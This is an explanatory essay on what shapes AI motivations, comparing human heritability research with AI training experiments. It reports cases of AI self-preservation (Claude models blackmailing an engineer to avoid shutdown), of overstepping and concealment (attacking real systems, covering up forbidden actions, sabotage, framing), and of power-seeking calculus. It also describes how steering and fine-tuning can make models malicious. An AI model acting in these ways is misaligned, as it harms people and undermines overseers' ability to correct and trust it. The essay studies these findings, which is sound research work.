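increase in chance of success × value of goal > expected cost of failure + aversion to the means

Suppose an agent values its goal at 100, and power would raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. The left side is (0.6 − 0.3) × 100 = 30, whether the goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips. If the expected loss from failure is 10, the agent will try to seize power unless its aversion to doing so is at least 20.

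Training could change any of these quantities. Carlsmith similarly considers how much an AI wants power, how content it is without it, how much it fears a failed attempt to gain it, and how averse it is to the methods required. An AI that cares mainly about how it acts, and little about distant outcomes, might never try to gain power. Instrumental convergence therefore applies to capable agents with ambitious long-term goals and few scruples, which developers may be able to avoid building.

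The tendency to protect one's goals also has exceptions. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years on a disarmament project to prevent nuclear war. He refuses a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is, because taking it would lead him to abandon the project. But people are often happy for their desires to change as they get older. Byrnes concludes that wanting to protect its goals would be "a very strong default" for an AI, but not inevitable.

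An agent has final aims for their own sake and instrumental aims as means to something else. A doctor who wants to build a hospital and a man who wants to ruin his neighbor both need money, but it matters a great deal which of them gets it. Carlsmith points out that the argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about equally to an AI with perfect long-term values, which would then use its power well. So even if capable agents with long-term goals tend to seek power, their kindness, cruelty or vengefulness may still be contingent.

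An instrumental aim can also turn into a final one. An AI that often earns reward by gathering resources might come to want them for their own sake, as a miser does with money. Carlsmith mentions this as one possible explanation for some of the power-seeking researchers have already seen in AI models.

### What corresponds to genes and upbringing in an AI?

Inferences from people to AI depend on which parts of human development correspond to which parts of AI training. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes writes that genes specify many small components of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which handle drives such as hunger, while the cortex and several other regions mainly run powerful learning algorithms. On this view, the genome resembles the code for a learning algorithm and a reward function.

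| In people or animals | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Source code, including the learning algorithm and reward function | Developers write the code on purpose, and can copy a finished AI with everything it has learned |
| Home | Training data and simulated surroundings | Training changes an AI's internal connections directly, while parents can only influence what their child experiences |
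| Chance | Random starting connections and the random order of the data | Developers can record the random choices, repeat a training run and discard bad results |
| Breeding | Choosing the best of several trained models | Most training adjusts a single model in a calculated direction, without waiting for a useful variant to appear |

The comparison between home and training data fits language models especially badly. During pretraining, models are scored only on how well they predict text, and they learn most of what they know about kindness and cruelty from that text. Learning to predict the text therefore creates much of the model's mind, whereas a home surrounds a mind that already exists. So even if ordinary homes have little lasting effect on personality, that is no reason to think training data has little effect on a language model.

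Breeding resembles AI training more closely in one respect. Belyaev's test could favor fearless foxes as well as friendly ones, and AI developers may likewise reward behavior that could come from more than one motive.

Heritability has no fixed meaning for AI. Suppose 100 companies train AIs with the same code but different data, and count the code as the genome. Leaving chance aside, the heritability of any difference between their AIs is 0. If the companies use the same data but different code, it is 1. The figure depends entirely on what the companies varied, so a developer can't use it to decide whether changing the code or the data would be the better way to make an AI honest.

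### What can differences between people show about other minds?

All the people in twin and adoption studies have the same basic kind of brain. Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* explains why this matters, using a plot from an old science fiction show. A captain finds that a lever on a captured alien ship lets the ship pass through asteroids. He pries the lever off and takes it to his own ship, leaving behind the machinery it controlled.

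Yudkowsky thinks people who propose to raise an AI with kind but firm parents overlook what a child brings to its upbringing. Such parents may help a child become kind, but only because the child has inherited ways of responding to them. Nobody could raise a fish as a Mormon, because a fish lacks those responses. They are easy to overlook in children because every child has them, while upbringing varies enough for us to notice its effects.

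By the same reasoning, we shouldn't assume that an AI would resist its training as children resist their parents. Byrnes cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued in the 1970s that parents and children have partly different evolutionary interests. Natural selection should therefore favor children who don't let their parents mold them completely, but AI didn't evolve under this selection. A capable AI might resist training for a different reason, to protect its existing goals, but that reason wouldn't apply until it had goals.

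Human differences show that intelligence doesn't determine final aims, at least at the human level. Equally clever people can be generous or callous. Ordinary genetic differences and accidents of development produce much of this variety without any change to the basic design of the brain. Other designs might allow a much wider range of motives, and we can't tell from studying people where in that range a particular training method would put an AI.

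Yudkowsky and Soares see the variety of human values as a bad sign for AI, because engineers want a process that gives the same result every time. But much of that variety arises because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, and AI training has no equivalent. Identical twins and clonal fish make a better comparison. Individuals with the same genes still differ, so two AIs trained with the same code and data might also end up with different motives. Researchers can test this by training the same model more than once.

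## What do experiments on AI models show about where their motivations come from?

Twin and adoption researchers rely on naturally occurring differences in relatedness and upbringing to separate one influence from another. AI researchers can rerun a model's training, swap training stages between models, or change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. So far they have mostly used these methods to study things that are easy to measure, such as test answers, reasoning errors and favorite animals. Work on callousness, deceit and blackmail is more recent.

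### The same training, run again

To train a language model, a program gives the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns, random starting values and then shuffles the training text. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two models that differ only in their seeds are like identical twins raised together, so any difference between them corresponds to E, the nonshared environment.

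*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty small language models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned the same skills at about the same stage and usually reached similar accuracy. The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, whose errors jumped during training.

Models with similar scores can still give different answers. The researchers measured agreement on individual questions with a statistic called kappa:

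kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. For four-option questions with a chance agreement of 0.25, this means two models gave the same answer about 62 percent of the time (0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75). Much of the disagreement may come from guessing, since small models lack the knowledge to answer many of the questions.

Scores for gender stereotyping, the closest thing to a character trait in the study, varied a lot between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. Human twin studies have the same problem, because E includes measurement error.

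Chance also matters in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two larger models three times each with different random seeds and tested them for 32 cognitive biases. One is preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. Some biases were strong with one seed and close to zero with another.

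None of these experiments repeated the full training of a large modern model, and none measured kindness or spite. They show that chance can change a model's answers while leaving its abilities much the same, but they don't show how much chance changes a model's motives.

### Swapping the later training

Itzhak and colleagues also ran something like an adoption study. Their two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, are normally fine-tuned on different collections of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned each model on both collections, using three seeds for every combination. They treated each resulting model's bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between the models.

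| How the researchers grouped the models | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| By fine-tuning data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| At random | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Models that began as the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. The gap between the two distances was about three times as large for pretraining (0.14) as for fine-tuning data (0.05), though the groups still overlapped a great deal. The pattern was also the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

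OLMo and T5 have different architectures as well as different pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Adoption studies have a similar limit, because birth mothers influence their children through pregnancy as well as genes. The result also doesn't mean that the biases are innate, because the tendencies a model has before finetuning are mostly learned from text.

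The small effect of fine-tuning data, like a low estimate of C, the shared environment, applies only to the range of variation studied. Both collections were ordinary instruction data, and neither was meant to make a model more or less biased. Swapping one for the other changed little, but the experiment didn't test what a developer could achieve with unusual data chosen to change a model's biases.

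### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Fine-tuning data can also change a model in ways that nobody would expect from reading it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

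1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not between models with independent random starting values. They gave a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point helps. If two models start with the same parameters, a change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to move its other behavior toward the teacher's.

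*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) later tested which parts of being "the same model" matter, using pairs of small Pythia models that shared their starting values, the order of their training data, both or neither. The researchers had to retrain some models because a published set labeled as having different starting values actually shared them, a mistake similar to classifying identical twins as fraternal in a twin study. For each student model, they checked whether it preferred the animal more strongly than every comparison model trained on ordinary numbers did.

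| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every comparison model | Median rise in those students' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting values only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

As with human relatives, teacher and student models resembled each other most when they had the most in common. But a shared start was not necessary. In a second family of models, sharing pretraining text helped at least as much as sharing starting values. When students learned from the teacher's full predicted probabilities rather than from the numbers it generated, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

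These preferences can be fragile. Nief and colleagues taught a student to favor wolves in this way, and the share of its answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent when it was given the same opening instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the share was only 12.9 percent. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's parameters instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after adjusting all the parameters of a small model, so the add-on can't be the whole explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen, two larger models from different developers.

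The students may not be acquiring preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in these studies always like the animal in question. So a student might pick up a liking for owls, or just a tendency to mention them. Using a teacher that hated owls would help separate the two, because a student that had only learned to mention owls might still name them as its favorite.

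If more serious traits are passed on the same way, a model's character could depend on which other model wrote its training data, and a developer who read all of that data might find nothing wrong with it.

### Narrow training that changes a model's whole character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

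Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on bad advice can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers led to slightly more of these harmful answers than absurd ones did.

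One possible explanation is that wrong answers contain enough detail for the model to copy the character of whoever would write them. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for its own answers. Rewarding wrong answers also made models broadly malicious. Because a score carries far less information than a page of text, they concluded that the malicious character was probably already available in the model.

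The researchers then compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recurring patterns called features. Of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehavior. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the harmfully trained models behave better. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering.

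*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made models that had behaved well give malicious answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering the other way brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

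A feature is a pattern of activity that depends on a great many parameters, so steering it is more like breeding foxes for tameness than changing a single gene. Steering a feature is therefore less different from the thousands of tiny genetic effects on human personality than it may appear.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* proposes an explanation for why narrow training spreads. A persona, in its loose definition, is a bundle of traits that tend to go together. The argument runs roughly as follows:

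1. In the text that models learn from, some traits occur together. Characters who give reckless advice, for example, may also be cruel.
2. Models learn these bundles during pretraining.
3. Post-training mostly builds the model's usual character, the helpful assistant, by recombining bundles that already exist.
4. Rewarding one trait therefore tends to bring out others from the same bundle, including traits that nobody trained.

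If this is right, developers could use a persona to influence behavior that they can't train directly. The Center is especially interested in preventing sadistic and spiteful personas, because it thinks a powerful AI with such traits could cause outcomes worse than the loss of everything valuable.

Fine-tuning seems able to repair a model's behavior as well as damage it. Wang and colleagues restored a damaged model's good behavior by fine-tuning it on about 200 harmless examples. But developers can also cause damage by accident, and not every model responds in the same way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on real answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers made the models misbehave, and the most upvoted answers did too, to a lesser extent. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that natural human-written data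 caused broad misbehavior only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make a model learn bad financial advice without becoming worse in general. They varied how quickly it learned over the course of training, but no schedule gave noticeably better behavior for the same amount of learning. On ordinary user questions, the harmlessness of a damaged model's answers correlated at about 0.30 with the harmlessness of the original pretrained model's answers. The original model therefore accounted for about 9 percent (0.30²) of the differences between questions, and the new training also had an effect.

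### Steering callousness and deceit

Researchers can also start with a trait and look for the activity that goes with it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers average a model's internal activity while it displays a trait, and again while it doesn't:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

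Adding some of this vector to the model's activity should strengthen the trait, and subtracting some should weaken the trait. Researchers can also use the vector to check whether a model is drifting toward the trait during training.

Steering works well for some traits and poorly for others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) divides traits into those a model shows naturally, those that steering can bring out, and those that resist it, and argues that thinking of steering as a set of sliders is misleading. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that steering carried over unevenly between tasks and became less effective as researchers combined more traits.

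Steering also tends to only partly correct the effects of bad training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent, and steering it toward honesty lowered the rate to 21–24 percent. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering a model during training to keep it from acquiring a trait also only partly suppressed the trait.

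Two recent studies applied these ideas to the dark traits. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, steered the same kind of Llama model with features that distinguished manipulative answers from kind ones. They then gave it questionnaires and practical scenarios, such as whether to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage. On scales from 1 to 5, the results included:

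| Measure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish or hostile choices, 12 scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| Callousness, self-rated | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering, self-rated | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| Understanding of others' feelings, self-rated | 3.92 | 3.50 |
| Deceptive choices, 2 of the 12 scenarios | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model's callousness rose sharply, but its understanding of feelings fell only a little, a pattern also seen in people with dark traits. Its level of deception did not change, and Berg and Lulla suggest that exploitation and deception depend on separate processes in the model.

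Their main test of deception is weak evidence for this. The model advised another player on which of two options to choose, and could profit by lying. Its answers were the same in every condition, even when the researchers told it to act as a Machiavellian, so the test may not be able to detect deceit in this model. The two deception scenarios are better evidence because the instruction changed its scores on them. Under the Machiavellian instruction, the average over all 12 scenarios was 4.83, only two points in total below the maximum, so neither deception scenario can have scored below 3. Still, two scenarios are very few, and the researchers tested only one model, five times in each condition.

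If the separation is real, it is evidence against a single core behind all dark traits, at least in this model. But steering raised self-rated enjoyment of suffering along with callousness, so it didn't separate malice (a negative *w*) from indifference (a *w* of zero).

Steering changed the model predictably in only one direction. Steering it in the kind direction hardly changed its choices in the scenarios, perhaps because they were already close to the minimum. But its self-rated callousness rose slightly, from 1.77 to 2.10, and it endorsed harm in 40 percent of dilemmas where the harm did little good, up from 20 percent.

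The effect also depends on how researchers choose the features. Features chosen because their labels mentioned threats or narcissism made the model describe itself as darker, but did not make its choices in the 12 scenarios darker. A developer who relied on questionnaires would have thought that the two ways of choosing features had similar effects.

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning instead of steering, training leading language models on statements from psychologists' questionnaires about dark traits. Training on as few as 36 statements changed the models' moral judgments and other behavior that the statements didn't mention. The researchers had also tested 318 people, and they report that the models' new profiles closely resembled those of people with dark traits.

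This resemblance doesn't show that the models and the people have similar motives. Language models learn from text that includes psychology papers and novels about manipulative people, so a few statements may be enough to indicate which kind of character to imitate. The result still supports the Center's view that traits come in bundles and that developers can produce a whole bundle with very little data.

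### Which character training carries over?

Anthropic's attempts suggest that making a model reliably good is harder than making one callous, which a few dozen statements can do. In tests with fictional companies, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to fix this in experiments on older models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three situations, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Data sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

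| Additional training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar situations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same with reasons, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

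Training on thousands of examples of good behavior in situations nearly the same as the test had little effect by itself. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. In the most efficient training, which resembled the test least, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This training also produced the best results in a broader audit of the model's behavior. Training on imitations of the test improved test scores but did little to improve behavior elsewhere.

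Anthropic had used such imitations in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Training on texts about it, together with stories about admirable AIs, also cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though few of the stories resembled the test. In another experiment, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

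Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the tests, the model used software tools on its own, and it seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs in stories behave. One piece of evidence is that it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So some of its good behavior didn't extend to roles other than the Claude character.

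Narrow training remains a problem. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in a December 2026 update that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The update also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

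Other Anthropic research is more encouraging about problems that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each failure, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not used, to long conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

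These findings are compatible. Developers can reduce a failure they know about and can test for, and some of the improvement will carry over. It is much harder to give a model a character that holds in situations nobody has thought of. Bad character may spread more easily than good character, but no experiment has compared the two fairly. The experiments with harmful training started from well-behaved models and tested for any misbehavior at all, while Anthropic was trying to eliminate misbehavior.

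### Why do rival companies' models have such similar values?

If motivations depended heavily on the details of training, we might expect different companies' models to have quite different values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested this with ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option expressed a different value, such as security, power or concern for others. They counted how often each model chose each value.

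The results correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. For pairs of people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

The contrast is partly due to sample size. Each person answered only about 107 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000. For a value chosen 10 percent of the time, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 107), or about 3 percentage points, for a person and about 0.2 points for those models. Random error therefore makes people look less alike than they are but barely affects the models. People also gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 percent of the time. Even so, error alone is unlikely to produce correlations as low as −0.79.

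The average model also matched the average person almost perfectly, at 0.99. The models may therefore have converged on whatever most people would choose, as we might expect after training on human text. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that most leading models are closest to the same human value profile, but that this profile is extreme, outside the normal human range. Both findings could be right if models rank values as people do but apply that ranking more rigidly. Huang and colleagues similarly found that models scored higher than people on the values that both preferred.

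Ten training processes in two countries produced similar values, but this doesn't show that the values are overdetermined, because the companies used similar text and were all trying to make a helpful and inoffensive assistant. Comparing their models has the same weakness as a twin study of a motive that everyone shares, since the causes that matter most may hardly vary. GPT-4o was one of the ten models, and training it on a few thousand pieces of bad advice was enough to make it malicious. Its values were therefore highly contingent on its later training, even though rival companies' models had nearly the same ones.

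### Would these traits last in a more capable system?

All these experiments measure traits that models display. A motivation would matter in a far more capable system only if it persisted in new situations, after further training, and when the system had opportunities that no current model has.

Many displayed traits fail the first of these tests. Instructing Berg and Lulla's model to act as a Machiavellian raised its score from 1.38 to 4.83, a far larger change than steering produced. The change would presumably have disappeared along with the instruction, just as an actor who plays Iago doesn't become treacherous. Huang and colleagues also found that the values models claimed on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values they chose in practical dilemmas. Asking a model about its motives is therefore a poor way to learn about them. The low correlation doesn't show that models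 lack motives, since the figure for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

The tests of malice have another weakness. The model had nothing to lose by giving a cruel answer to a questionnaire, so its answer can't show whether it would give up anything it valued to make someone suffer.

The evidence on whether traits survive further training is mixed. The good effects of Anthropic's documents survived reinforcement learning, though only on a fairly small model and with rewards for harmlessness. The damaged GPT-4o lost its malicious character after training on about 200 harmless examples. The model was probably not trying to protect a trait it lost so easily. A more capable system might resist such correction if it understood what its developers were doing and had goals of its own.

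It is hardest to test whether a trait survives as a system becomes more capable. Chen and colleagues applied their methods separately to larger models, which shows that the methods can work at those sizes, but not what happens to a trait as a single system improves. The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that its research on personas is a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. If heavy reinforcement learning always produces certain tendencies because they help with almost any goal, choosing a persona may not prevent them. Powerful AI might also have personas too alien to describe in terms of human psychology.

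Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He says he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but he remains very worried about future systems.

Finding out what a system wants may also become harder. Researchers often look for motives in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, as Wang and colleagues did when they found models referring to a "bad boy persona". Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers will therefore depend more on reading a model's internal activity, with tools like those used to find the toxic persona.
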